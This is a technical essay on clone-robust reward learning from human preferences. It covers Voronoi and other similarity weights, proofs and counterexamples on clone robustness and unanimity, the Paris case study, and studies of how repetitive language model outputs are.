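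The formal definition adds only one clone, but the direct argument also covers several. If all the clones lie within ε of x, two of them can be up to 2ε apart, so Kε/4 becomes Kε/2. Δ is now the change in group weights after all the clones are added. With Voronoi weights, any number of clones can take a point of S from another response only if x was already within ε of being the nearest response to that point.

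A developer can estimate Δ by removing the suspected clones and finding the nearest remaining response to each of the same random points. Procaccia and colleagues note that other weighting schemes could balance the data. Berriaud (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, proposes axioms for weighting schemes in which similar elements share weight, and a general method for constructing such schemes in Euclidean spaces.

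### One distance for every candidate set

In the definition above, ε may depend on the candidate set M. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues instead requires a single distance ε that works for every M. This stronger guarantee is more useful to a developer who wants one similarity threshold for thousands of prompts. The survey credits the theorem to the 2025 paper, but the proof there lets ε depend on M, so it does not establish the stronger version.

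Stable group weights alone do not establish it either. Let S be the interval from 0 to 1, let M contain responses at 0.50 and 0.51, and add a clone of the first at 0.52. The weight of the group containing 0.50 and 0.52 rises from 0.505 to 0.99, because the clone is now the closest response to every point above 0.515. Δ is 0.97, and it stays near 1 if the distances between the responses all shrink together. The rewards hardly change, though, because the response at 0.51, which lost the weight, is a near-clone of the responses in the group that gained it.

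This observation leads to a proof of the stronger version, again not from the published papers. Choose an intermediate distance η, much larger than ε, and consider the points of S that the clone takes over from responses other than x:

- Some of them belonged to a response within η of x. That response and the clone have similar win rates and similar rewards, so the effect is at most of order η.
- The rest belonged to responses further away. These points lie in a thin layer just outside the cell of x. Measured outwards from x, the layer is at most about 2L²ε/η² thick, where L is the greatest distance between two points of S.

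Setting η to the cube root of ε makes both effects shrink in proportion to that cube root, whatever M contains. The survey's version of the theorem therefore holds for any bounded S with positive volume. However, when S is a unit cube, the constant in this bound grows exponentially with the dimension, so the theorem gives no usable threshold for an embedding with over a thousand dimensions.

### Mean rewards remain out of reach

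Stable rewards may not be what a developer wants. One natural target is the mean reward of each response across the population, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover it from win rates alone. Their proof uses two responses, a and b, and two populations, each split equally between two types of annotator. All annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and value a at 0.

| Reward of b | Type 1 (50%) | Type 2 (50%) | Mean |
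|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Population 2 | ln κ | ln((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)) | about ½ ln(κ/2) for large κ |

In population 1, a beats b with probability 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. In population 2, the probability is

½ · 1/(1 + κ) + ½ · (2κ − 1)/(3κ + 3) = (2κ + 2)/(6κ + 6) = 1/3

for any κ above 1/2. The two populations therefore produce identical data, and any method must give them the same rewards. With κ = 1,000, the mean reward of b is 0.69 in the first population and 3.11 in the second. Whatever gap between a and b the method reports, it is wrong by at least 1.2 for one of them, and a larger κ makes this error as large as we like.

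In the example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, described earlier, annotators always pick the response they value more. A Bradley–Terry annotator instead chooses noisily, so their own win rates reveal the strength of their preferences, but averaging over annotators destroys that information. For example, type 1 in population 2 picks b 99.9% of the time, and the win rate would hardly change if that type valued b twice as much.

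Similarity weights cannot help here because they change how the fit combines win rates and add no information about individual annotators. Different data can provide that information. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, for linear models under mild conditions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one identifies the whole distribution of annotator types. In a related model, asking annotators to choose the best of three responses has a similar effect.

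Halpern and colleagues also report a bound on the loss in mean reward, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved for rewards between 0 and 1. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with their rewards multiplied by η, the response with the highest average win rate has a mean reward within a factor of order η² of the best available. The result allows different ways of sampling the compared pairs, so it should extend to the top response under similarity weights.

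### Rewards with shared parameters

The direct bound requires a separate first-order condition for each response, which a real reward model doesn't have because its rewards all depend on the same parameters. The simplest such model is linear. It assigns the reward θ·y to a response with embedding y, where θ is a vector of parameters, and it replaces the penalty on individual rewards with a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² on the parameters.

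Clone robustness still holds in this model. The curvature of the objective is now at least λ in every direction of θ, however small the weights are. Adding a near-clone changes the gradient of the objective at the old θ by order Δ + ε, so the new minimum is within order (Δ + ε)/λ of the old one. The original and its clone also get nearly the same reward because their embeddings are nearly the same.

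Another basic property, *unanimity* (also called Pareto optimality), holds with free rewards but not in general. It requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. With free rewards, the weighted MLE satisfies unanimity for any positive weights. If everyone prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against every response, so x has the higher weighted average win rate.

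A linear reward can break unanimity even with a single type of annotator. This example is adapted from Hollender and Kraiczy, who fix the length of θ instead of penalizing it. Responses a, b and c lie at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Annotators follow Bradley–Terry and value a response at half its first coordinate plus its second, so a, b and c have rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the fitted θ is about (0.18, −0.01), which gives rewards of about 0.18, 0 and −0.02. The fit ranks b above c, although every annotator values c more.

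The comparisons of a with b and c dominate this fit, and they mostly favor a higher first coordinate. Only the comparison of b with c shows clearly that the second coordinate is good, but that comparison has little influence because b and c are so close together. Since b and c are near-clones, clone robustness requires only that their rewards be close, so it allows the fit to rank them in the wrong order.

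A smaller penalty would fix this case, but not cases where annotators disagree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear rewards can violate unanimity under a wide range of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss without any penalty. The proof starts with three responses that two groups of annotators rank in opposite orders, and adds a near-copy of each. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the fit ranks the original higher. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that opposing choices penalize large reward gaps in both directions, so disagreement limits the length of θ much as an explicit penalty would.

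This counterexample still holds with similarity weights. If the three groups have equal weights, the weighted objective, like the unweighted one, approaches the objective for the three original responses as the copies move closer. The same reversal then occurs if the penalty is small enough.

Hollender and Kraiczy find conditions under which a linear fit respects unanimity. The differences between compared responses must point in all directions equally often and have the same length, and at least two annotators must want different things. Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference, but evening out the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more of them.

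Similarity weights even out the distribution of responses, but not the directions of the differences between them. If responses fill a long, thin rectangle evenly, most of the differences between them still run along its length. Correcting for direction would require a weight for each pair of responses. These pair weights are not generally products of two response weights, so the clone guarantee would need a new proof.

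Another option is to choose the reward without minimizing a loss. Ge and colleagues build a linear rule that satisfies unanimity by construction. It orders responses by how many rivals each one beats by majority, as far as a linear reward allows. However, copies of a rival count as additional victories, so this rule can reintroduce sensitivity to clones. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real preference data. None of these results combines unanimity with clone robustness for a reward model with shared parameters.

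### From rewards to the language model

The guarantee covers rewards, but users see the responses of the trained language model. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the response's reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, the odds between two responses therefore change by a factor of at most exp(2βδ). At β = 20, keeping the odds from changing by more than 10% requires a δ of about 0.0024.

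In the unit-square example with a negligible penalty, training multiplies the odds of a against b by 3.7 without the near-clone, but by only 1.1 with it. The trained models would behave quite differently, even though both reward models rank a first and no reward differs between them by more than 0.045. A large λ lowers the reward bound but doesn't solve this problem, because it also shrinks the rewards, and a developer must then raise β to get the same effect from training. The effect on the odds depends on the ratio β/λ, Δ and ε.

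Even with perfectly clone-robust rewards, a language model can produce one answer more often than another because it has more wordings. Suppose the original model produces one answer in thirty wordings and another in only one, with all 31 responses equally likely. If all of them have the same reward, training does not change their probabilities, and the first answer appears 97% of the time. At β = 20, the second answer would need a reward 0.17 higher than the first's to become equally likely.

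This follows from the training objective, which is designed to keep the new model close to the original. The similarity weights affect only the rewards, so a model that fills M with paraphrases of one answer will tend to keep producing that answer after training, unless the answer's reward is clearly lower than the alternatives' rewards.

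## What has been tested, and how common are near-duplicates?

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted MLE in one case study, with a single prompt and no human participants. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote all the responses and simulated the annotators. The study is closer to practice than the theory in two respects: each response appears in only one comparison, as in most real datasets, and the simulated annotators need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

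### The Paris case study

The prompt is "Describe Paris", and each response focuses on romance, art or food. Before each choice, gpt-4o-mini received instructions to act as one of three types of visitor:

| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Counterpart in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really likes | mildly interested | very uninterested | a |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really likes | b |
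| Food | very uninterested | really likes | mildly interested | c |

These are the preferences of the a, b, c counterexample put into words, with the same population shares.

To build the first dataset, "Original", Procaccia and colleagues drew two topics at random, possibly the same one twice, and had the model write a short description of Paris for each. They then drew an annotator type according to the population shares and asked the model, in that role, which description it preferred. They repeated this 1,000 times. They built the second dataset, "Clones", the same way but added a fourth topic, restaurants, as a near-clone of food. The expected share of responses about food or restaurants therefore rises from a third to a half, as the share of c does when someone copies it.

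To calculate what the standard MLE should do with these data, suppose every annotator always picks the topic they like more, treats restaurants as food, and chooses at random within a topic. In the first dataset, romance then has an average win rate of 53%, art 50% and food 47%. In the second, romance falls to 50% and art rises to 55%, because art beats food 70% of the time and romance beats food only 40% of the time.

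For the reward models, Procaccia and colleagues embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and reduced each embedding to 1,500 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. A two-layer neural network with a hidden size of 32 turned each reduced embedding into a reward. They trained it for 500 steps, in batches of 512 comparisons, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They drew the 100,000 random points for the Voronoi weights from the unit cube in this 1,500-dimensional space, which was their main choice of S.

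The results match the calculation. Under the standard MLE, romance has the highest mean reward in the first dataset and art has the highest in the second. Under the weighted MLE, each topic's mean reward is about the same in both datasets. Procaccia and colleagues repeated the weighted fit with a second choice of S, which contains only vectors whose coordinates are all within a factor of two of the corresponding coordinates of some observed response. Romance again came first in both datasets. They report these results in charts, without numerical values for the rewards.

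### How much weight the result can bear

Chance could explain the change under the standard MLE more easily than the size of the datasets suggests. Procaccia and colleagues argue that with so much data, random variation alone cannot account for it, but only about 222 of the 1,000 comparisons in the first dataset set romance against art, and only about 125 in the second. If annotators always followed their stated tastes, about one dataset in ten would put art ahead of romance even without the restaurants, and about one in twenty would keep romance ahead with them. The observed reversal is still by far the most likely outcome. But averaging over 20 training runs removes only the randomness of training, and the paper describes just one dataset of each kind. Drawing each dataset several times would take little work and would settle whether chance produced the reversal.

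The stability of the weighted fit is harder to interpret, because a reward model that learned nothing would also be stable. It therefore matters whether the weighted model still predicts choices well, but Procaccia and colleagues do not report accuracy on held-out comparisons. The network has at least 48,000 parameters and trained on the same 1,000 comparisons about 256 times, so it could have memorized many of them. The result with the second choice of S is somewhat reassuring, because romance, the topic with the highest average win rate when each topic counts once, still ranked first.

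They also computed the principal components separately for each dataset, so the same unit cube covers different regions of the original embedding space in the two fits. The robustness theorem, however, assumes that S stays fixed.

Restaurants are a near-clone of food only in a looser sense than the theory's. The experiment adds about 500 newly written descriptions of restaurants to about 500 descriptions of food, rather than adding a single paraphrase, and the instructions to the annotators don't mention restaurants. The first dataset is also full of near-duplicates, with over 600 short descriptions of Parisian food by the same model. In effect, the experiment varies the share of the dataset devoted to one broad topic. This is a realistic problem, and arguably more important than stray paraphrases, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

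The study also does not compare Voronoi weights with other remedies. These include halving the weight of every response about food or restaurants, which requires knowing the topics, and clustering the embeddings or removing close duplicates, which does not. The result therefore supports correcting for imbalance in general more than it supports Voronoi weights in particular. Procaccia and colleagues did not train a language model on the rewards, so the effect on what users would read is unknown.

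They present the case study as an illustration and draw no conclusion from it about how common clones are. They expect ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" to be more balanced than answers written on separate assigned topics.

### Later experiments

No later experiment with similarity-weighted reward learning is known as of December 2026. The survey by Halpern and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the method, restates the theorem but reports no new test. The closest related work is on variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which have other aims.

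*Sem-DPO* (2025), a method for rewriting prompts, puts a similarity weight in the loss. The weight is exp(−α d), where d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original prompt and the preferred output, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. This reduces the influence of outputs that stray from the prompt. Fifty identical outputs would each get the same weight as a single one, so the method does not correct for clones.

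*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) samples a pool of responses to each prompt, scores each by how much it differs from the rest, and uses these scores together with rewards to choose the training pairs. It leaves the loss unchanged. Because the method aims to make the model's output more varied, a response can gain from being rare, whereas under the weighted MLE a response's own weight cancels out of its ranking.

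*Narrative Flattening* (2026) mentions work from 2025 that adds deviation terms to the DPO objective, also to retain variation. If such a term measures how far a response is from other answers to the same prompt, it is closer to similarity weighting than the other two methods. But it may not make a group of copies count only once. For example, if ten responses are equally far from one another and one is copied, the average distance from either copy to the other ten responses is 90% of the original's average distance before copying. Weights proportional to average distance would therefore give the pair 1.8 times the original's weight.

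### How often language models repeat themselves

There is much more evidence on repetition among model responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real user requests that have no single right answer and chose 100 to study closely. They sampled 50 responses to each of the 100 from every model, using settings that allow considerable randomness, and report results for 25 models in detail. They measured similarity as the cosine between the responses' embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, and used the same embedding model as the Paris study.

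The average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Responses by different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair, so sampling from several models does not guarantee variety. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

Responses with a similarity of 0.8 are often not near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired responses, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference for the scale and note that it is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the original study's data, using pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a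 thief. They identified the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the texts. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from sharing a topic, length and tone. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after this correction. Repetition also persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 9,000 metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model.

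Voronoi weights use distances, which can be computed from these similarities. For embeddings of length one, a similarity of s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s), so a similarity of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.63 and a similarity of 0.71 gives 0.76. Two versions of one idea may therefore be only slightly closer together than two different ideas, and neither distance is small in the sense of the robustness theorem.

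Average similarity has another drawback as a measure of the clone problem. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a set of mild rephrasings of one answer can have the same average as a set with one dominant answer and a minority of different ones. Near-duplicates do little harm in the first set, because there is no second group whose ranking they could distort, but they are dangerous in the second.

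The second description fits metaphors about time. A language model labelled what each of 750 responses compared time to, and 80.5% used a river. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor rather than a list, 85% used a river.

Suppose a developer drew pairs at random from those 617 responses. About 72% of the pairs would compare two river metaphors, 25% would compare a river metaphor with a different one, and only 2% would compare two other metaphors. Under the standard MLE, a river metaphor would be the opponent in 85% of the comparisons that determine any response's average win rate. The order of the thief and weaver metaphors would then depend almost entirely on which does better against river metaphors. Similarity weights could reduce the river metaphors' influence if the embedding places them close together.

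Time is an extreme example, as it was the least varied of the twelve topics by average similarity within a model. Nobody knows whether human writers would give more varied responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The lack of a human comparison matters less for reward learning than for claims about human creativity, because the fit depends on which responses are in M, regardless of who wrote them.

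For clones to cause harm, annotators must also disagree, and they often do on open-ended requests. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of a set of response pairs to such requests, opinions were often divided. Some of this disagreement may be harmless independent noise, but clones are a greater worry for open-ended requests than for questions with one correct answer.

### How preference datasets sample their responses

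Most preference datasets take their candidate responses from the same kind of repeated sampling. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), developers typically draw each candidate independently from one or several models and show annotators at most four per prompt. The models have often already had preference training, which tends to narrow their output further. *Narrative Flattening* cites several studies in which tuned models produce less varied output than their predecessors.

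Zhang and colleagues measured what this procedure leaves out. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values, such as religious and traditional values or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. They then had 21 language models answer the same 60 everyday prompts and used another model to classify the values in the answers. The range of the models' answers in English covered only 41% of individual human preferences. Only 15% of sets of four independently sampled responses contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that stressed economic and physical security over self-expression. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

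For the metaphors about time, if 85% of the available responses use a river, all four candidates in a random set will use one about 52% of the time. The annotator's choice then gives no information about how rivers compare with other metaphors. Similarity weights cannot fix this, because they can make a rare kind of response count for more only if M contains it.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together and told it to make them represent diverse values. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the two coverage figures from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%. They also tested four alignment methods for steering models towards each set of values. All four worked better with the new candidates than with independently sampled ones, even when the independent samples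 came from 21 different models. They then used the approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

Rewording the prompt can also spread responses out. In the twelve-topic study by Schaeffer and colleagues, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The strongest rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, lowered this to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and the labelling model could not classify around 40% of responses, up from 20%.

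None of these studies counts near-duplicates in an existing preference dataset, and I found no other study that does. Zhang and colleagues' coverage figures come closest, but two responses can express the same values without being near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues list how often clones occur in practice as an open question. Answering it would require embedding the responses in a public dataset, choosing a distance within which people agree that two responses give the same answer, and measuring how much the resulting groups vary in size.

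## What other weights make a group of clones count once?

Voronoi weights are one option, and Procaccia and colleagues leave the question of which scheme performs best in practice to future work. To use the direct bound, a replacement needs positive weights that sum to one, and group weights that barely change when someone adds a near-clone.

Most candidates come from other fields, such as protein biology, ecology and benchmark design. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering before the fit. The survey by Halpern and colleagues presents Voronoi weights as the remedy for clones and does not discuss alternatives. The other schemes below were designed for different purposes, so they are only candidates for reward learning.

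To compare them, suppose M contains two responses, a and b, with a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical embeddings). By symmetry, each has half the weight. If someone adds exact copies of b, the copies and b should together still have half the weight.

### Inverse kernel density

A *kernel* k(x, y) turns distance into similarity. It equals 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance and the bandwidth h sets how far similarity reaches. Adding up a response's similarity to every response in M, itself included, estimates how crowded its region is. An obvious weight is therefore

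w(x) ∝ 1 / Σ k(x, y)

This works perfectly for tight groups that lie far apart. Each of n copies has a similarity sum of n and a raw weight of 1/n, so the group's total raw weight is 1 for any n.

When groups are closer together, adding copies to one group increases its share of the total weight. In the test case, a and b both start with a sum of 1.5. One copy of b raises the sum for a to 2 and the sum for b to 2.5. The raw weights are then 0.5 for a and 2/2.5 = 0.8 for b and its copy together, which is 0.615 of the total. The share of b grows because each copy of b also raises the sum for a, which lowers a's weight. With ten versions of b, their share is 0.85, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. Lower similarity slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. At a similarity of 0.01, a thousand versions of b still get 92% of the weight.

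In the earlier example with a, b and c, response b overtakes a once the group weight of c exceeds 0.425. If all three are equally similar, a single copy of c is enough when their similarity is above about 0.31. At a similarity of 0.1, it takes four copies. Schaeffer and colleagues found cosine similarities around 0.7 between different ideas for the same request, so cosine similarity itself would be a poor kernel.

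A narrower bandwidth reduces the leak, but if it is too narrow the kernel no longer recognizes near-clones. Suppose a is at 0 on a line, b is at 1, and a near-clone of b is at 1.1. With a Gaussian kernel, the group weight of b and its near-clone is:

| Bandwidth h | Group weight (ideal: 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.626 |
| 10 | 0.666 |

The three responses have equal weights when the bandwidth is very small, because each counts as unique, and when it is very large, because all count as copies of one another. In both cases the fit becomes the standard MLE (with a rescaled penalty). Exact copies still count as copies at a very small bandwidth, because their similarity is 1 at any bandwidth.

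### Neighbour counts

Biologists face the same imbalance when they compare versions of a protein from different species, because databases contain far more sequences from some branches of life than from others. They usually weight each sequence by one over the number of sequences that closely resemble it, including itself. *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* gives 70% to 90% identical positions as the typical range for the threshold of close resemblance. *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution* describes the aim as "an effective count of 1 per cluster".

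A neighbour count is a kernel sum in which similarity is either 0 or 1. Responses outside each other's radius don't lower each other's weights, but the weights jump when a response crosses the edge of the radius. *Phylogenetic Weighting Does Little to Improve the Accuracy of Evolutionary Coupling Analyses* (Hockenberry and Wilke, 2019) illustrates this with a threshold of 80%. Two sequences that are 81% identical and have no other neighbours get a weight of 0.5 each, the same as a pair that is 99% identical, whereas a pair that is 79% identical gets 1 each.

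The jump also breaks the group-weight condition. Suppose x lies just outside the radius of z, and someone adds a near-clone of x just inside it. The raw weights become 1/2 for x, 1/3 for the clone and 1/2 for z. After normalization, the group weight of x rises from 0.5 to 0.625, however close the clone is to x. More clones in the same place push it towards 1.

Hockenberry and Wilke also tested a graded count, in which similarity rises steadily from 0 at 80% identity to 1 at 100%. This removes the jump. Each sequence in the pair at 81% now gets a weight of 0.95, and each in the pair at 99% gets 0.51. However, the resulting weight is an inverse kernel density, so it leaks. Two sequences that are 90% identical have a graded similarity of 0.5, the same as in the test case above.

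The study compared several schemes on 150 protein families by predicting which parts of each protein touch. The 80% threshold improved the median accuracy by about 2% over equal weights, and the graded version did not do significantly better. These results included a standard correction to the scores. Without it, the predictions were much less accurate, and one weighting scheme improved them by 44%. This suggests that the benefit of weighting depends heavily on the rest of the method. The study did not measure stability when someone adds copies, so it provides little evidence about clone robustness.

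It also shows that the overall scale of the weights matters, because the fitting software adjusts its penalty to their sum. Any comparison of schemes for reward learning would need to control for this, for example by making each scheme's weights sum to one and tuning λ separately for each.

### Clusters and trees

Another approach is to sort the responses into clusters, give each cluster the same weight, and split that weight equally among its members. Adding copies then has no effect, as long as the clusters stay the same.

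A near-clone of one response can change the weight of another. Suppose the rule joins any two responses closer than some threshold, and a and b are just too far apart to join. Adding a near-copy of a that is slightly closer to b links all three into one cluster. There are now two clusters instead of three, so the weight of c rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though nobody copied c. In the earlier example, this puts b ahead of a.

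Fixing the number of clusters causes a different problem. The k-means method places a given number of centres to minimize the total squared distance from each response to its nearest centre. Take two single responses at distance 1, and a remote group of near-copies that forms two equal clumps 0.1 apart. With three centres and more than 200 near-copies, splitting the near-copies and merging the two single responses gives a smaller total than keeping the near-copies together. The near-copies then count twice, and the two single responses together count once.

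Hockenberry and Wilke describe two schemes that avoid a single cut-off by computing weights from an evolutionary tree. Gerstein and colleagues divide the length of each branch among the sequences that descend from it. Altschul and colleagues treat the tree as an electrical circuit in which longer branches have more resistance, and weight each sequence by the current that reaches it. Both schemes should keep group weights stable if the tree places a near-clone on a very short branch next to its original. In the circuit, for example, splitting the end of a wire in two hardly changes the total current through it.

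Hierarchical clustering could build such a tree from embeddings, but the weights would depend on how reliable the tree is. Hockenberry and Wilke rebuilt their trees from resampled data and compared the new weights with the original ones. The median correlation was 0.84 for the branch-length scheme and 0.61 for the circuit scheme, which also gave generally poor predictions.

### Weights from the similarity matrix

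The inverse kernel density leaks because it counts every copy in full when it measures crowding. The remedy is to count each neighbour by its own weight. This means finding weights such that, for every response x,

Σ k(x, y) w(y) = 1

or Zw = 1 in matrix form, where Z is the table of all similarities. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to one.

In the test case, a and b each get a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667 before scaling. If copies of b are added, b and its copies still have a total weight of 0.667, because the equations contain their weights only as a sum. The group's share is therefore exactly 0.5 for any number of copies. The equations don't determine how the group divides its weight, but an equal split is a natural choice.

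These weights come from work on biodiversity, where researchers ask how many species a community effectively has if some are nearly alike. The sum of the unscaled weights, called the *magnitude*, serves as an "effective number of points" (*Scalably computing metric magnitude*, 2026). In a five-point example from *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (2023), the magnitude is close to 1 when the similarity scale is so coarse that the points merge, and approaches 5 when it is fine enough to separate them all. Tom Leinster showed in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) that once non-negative weights of this kind are scaled, every element has the same average similarity to an element drawn at random according to those weights.

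The choice of scale still matters. A very fine scale gives distinct responses equal weights, which reproduces the standard MLE. A very coarse scale gives more weight to extreme responses. For example, if the responses lie along a line and similarity is exp(−d/h), the two at the ends each get nearly half the total weight.

Some weights can also be negative. For example, if one response is at the centre of a square and four are at the corners, each at distance 1 from the centre, and similarity is exp(−d/2), then the equations give 0.45 to each corner and −0.08 to the centre. *Diversity Enhancement via Magnitude* (2022) observes that negative weights tend to occur just behind the boundary of a set of points. With a negative weight, the weighted MLE objective has no minimum, because the penalty term for that response falls without limit as its reward grows.

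A developer could instead choose the non-negative weights that maximize diversity, which can be measured as one over the average similarity of two random draws. According to *Quality-diversity in dissimilarity spaces* (2022), the best weights solve the same equations on a subset of the elements and are zero for the rest. The same weights maximize a family of diversity measures. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015), by Leinster and Mark Meckes, shows that no element needs a weight of zero if Z is positive definite and its original weights are all positive.

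In the square, each corner has a weight of one quarter and the centre has a weight of zero. With free rewards, the fit therefore doesn't determine the central response's reward. A developer could still compute that reward afterwards by solving the central response's first-order condition, in which the response's weight cancels.

Near-clones raise a further problem, which depends on the kernel. (The calculations here are not from the published papers.) Suppose a near-clone of b lies slightly further from a than b does, at a tenth of the kernel's length scale h:

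| Kernel | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of near-clone | Group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−d/h) | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian | 1.19 | −6.68 | 7.12 | 0.27 |

As the near-clone approaches b, the group's share returns to 0.5 with the first kernel but tends to about 0.23 with the Gaussian kernel. The two individual weights also diverge with the Gaussian kernel, one toward positive infinity and the other toward negative infinity. The cited works on magnitude use the first kernel.

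Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Z makes these weights less extreme, but it also lets exact copies slightly increase their group's influence. With a constant of 0.1, the Gaussian weights in the table become 0.63, 0.16 and 0.51, and the weight at the centre of the square becomes positive. In the test case, the share of b's group rises with the number of exact copies but never exceeds 0.55.

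### Local voting

Instead of starting from a formula, Berriaud and Wattenhofer start from properties that weights should have. In the 2026 conference version of *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, they apply their approach to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one score, where near-duplicate tasks give too much influence to one skill. They adopt five axioms:

- *Positivity*: every element has a positive weight.
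- *Symmetry*: if exchanging elements preserves all distances within the set, the exchanged elements have equal weights.
- *Clone fairness*: two elements that are close enough have nearly equal weights.
- *Continuity*: moving every element slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- *Locality*: adding a near-clone of x barely changes the weight of any element beyond a fixed distance from x.

For clone fairness and locality, the required closeness must be the same for every set of elements. For continuity, it may depend on the number of elements but on nothing else.

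Their construction for Euclidean spaces uses a radius R. Every point of the space within R of at least one response has one vote, which is split equally among all the responses within R of that point. The weight of a response is its share of all votes:

w(x) = (1/V) ∫ 1/n(s) ds

The integral runs over all points s within R of x, n(s) is the number of responses within R of s, and V is the volume of all points that have a vote. Voronoi weights instead give each point's whole vote to the nearest response. They need a reference space S rather than the radius that local voting uses.

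Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that local voting satisfies all five axioms, with 2R as the distance in the locality axiom. In a set of m responses, every weight is at least 1/m². Averaging the weights over a range of radii preserves the axioms. Using other notions of distance can violate the axioms. For example, the construction loses symmetry with city-block distance in the plane.

Under local voting, adding copies also raises a group's share, but only up to a limit. In the test case, if the balls of radius R around a and b share half their volume, one copy of b raises the group's share to 0.556. No number of copies can raise it above 2/3, because a always gets all the votes in the other half of its ball.

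The schemes compare as follows in the test case:

| Weights | Share of b's group after one copy | Limit with many copies | Status in reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.667 | 1 | Standard MLE |
| Inverse kernel density | 0.615 | 1 | Candidate |
| Neighbour count, a and b not neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 | Candidate |
| Neighbour count, a and b neighbours | 0.667 | 1 | Candidate |
| Clusters, a and b in different ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | Clustering suggested before the fit |
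| Clusters, a and b in the same one | 0.667 | 1 | Clustering suggested before the fit |
| Similarity matrix | 0.5 | 0.5 | Candidate |
| Local voting, balls half shared | 0.556 | 0.667 | Candidate |
| Voronoi | 0.5 | 0.5 | Proposed and tested |

Exact computation of local-voting weights could involve up to 2^m regions where balls overlap, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them by sampling:

1. Draw k random points from the ball of radius R around each response.
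2. For each point, count the responses within R of it, and take one over that count.
3. Average these values for each response.
4. Divide each average by the sum of all the averages.

The number of points needed to guarantee a given accuracy does not depend on the dimension, but it grows roughly with m². For 2,000 responses, guaranteeing with 95% confidence that no weight is off by more than 0.01 takes over 200 billion points per response in the worst case. With 1,000 points per response, the standard error of each average in step 3 is at most 0.016, which is accurate enough for a response with few neighbours.

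For weights averaged over many radii, Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest reusing random points from large balls in the smaller balls inside them. This would not help with text embeddings, because in 1,500 dimensions a random point in a ball has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of falling inside a ball with the same center and 99% of the radius.

### The objection to Voronoi weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that Voronoi weights can differ sharply between neighbours. In the unit-square example, the near-clone at (0.9, 1) has 16 times the weight of the original at (1, 1). As the clone moves closer, the original's weight shrinks towards zero and the clone's approaches 0.375. When the two coincide, both weights jump to 0.1875.

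In their second example, three responses lie a tiny distance apart on the bottom edge of the square, and the outer two have nearly half the weight each. When a fourth response is added just above the middle one, the new response gets a weight of about 0.75 and the outer two drop to about 0.125 each. They also criticize the dependence on an arbitrary reference space.

If the dataset is representative, neither jump changes the rewards much, because only a group's total weight has a noticeable effect. In the second example, all four responses are near-clones, so moving weight among them changes little.

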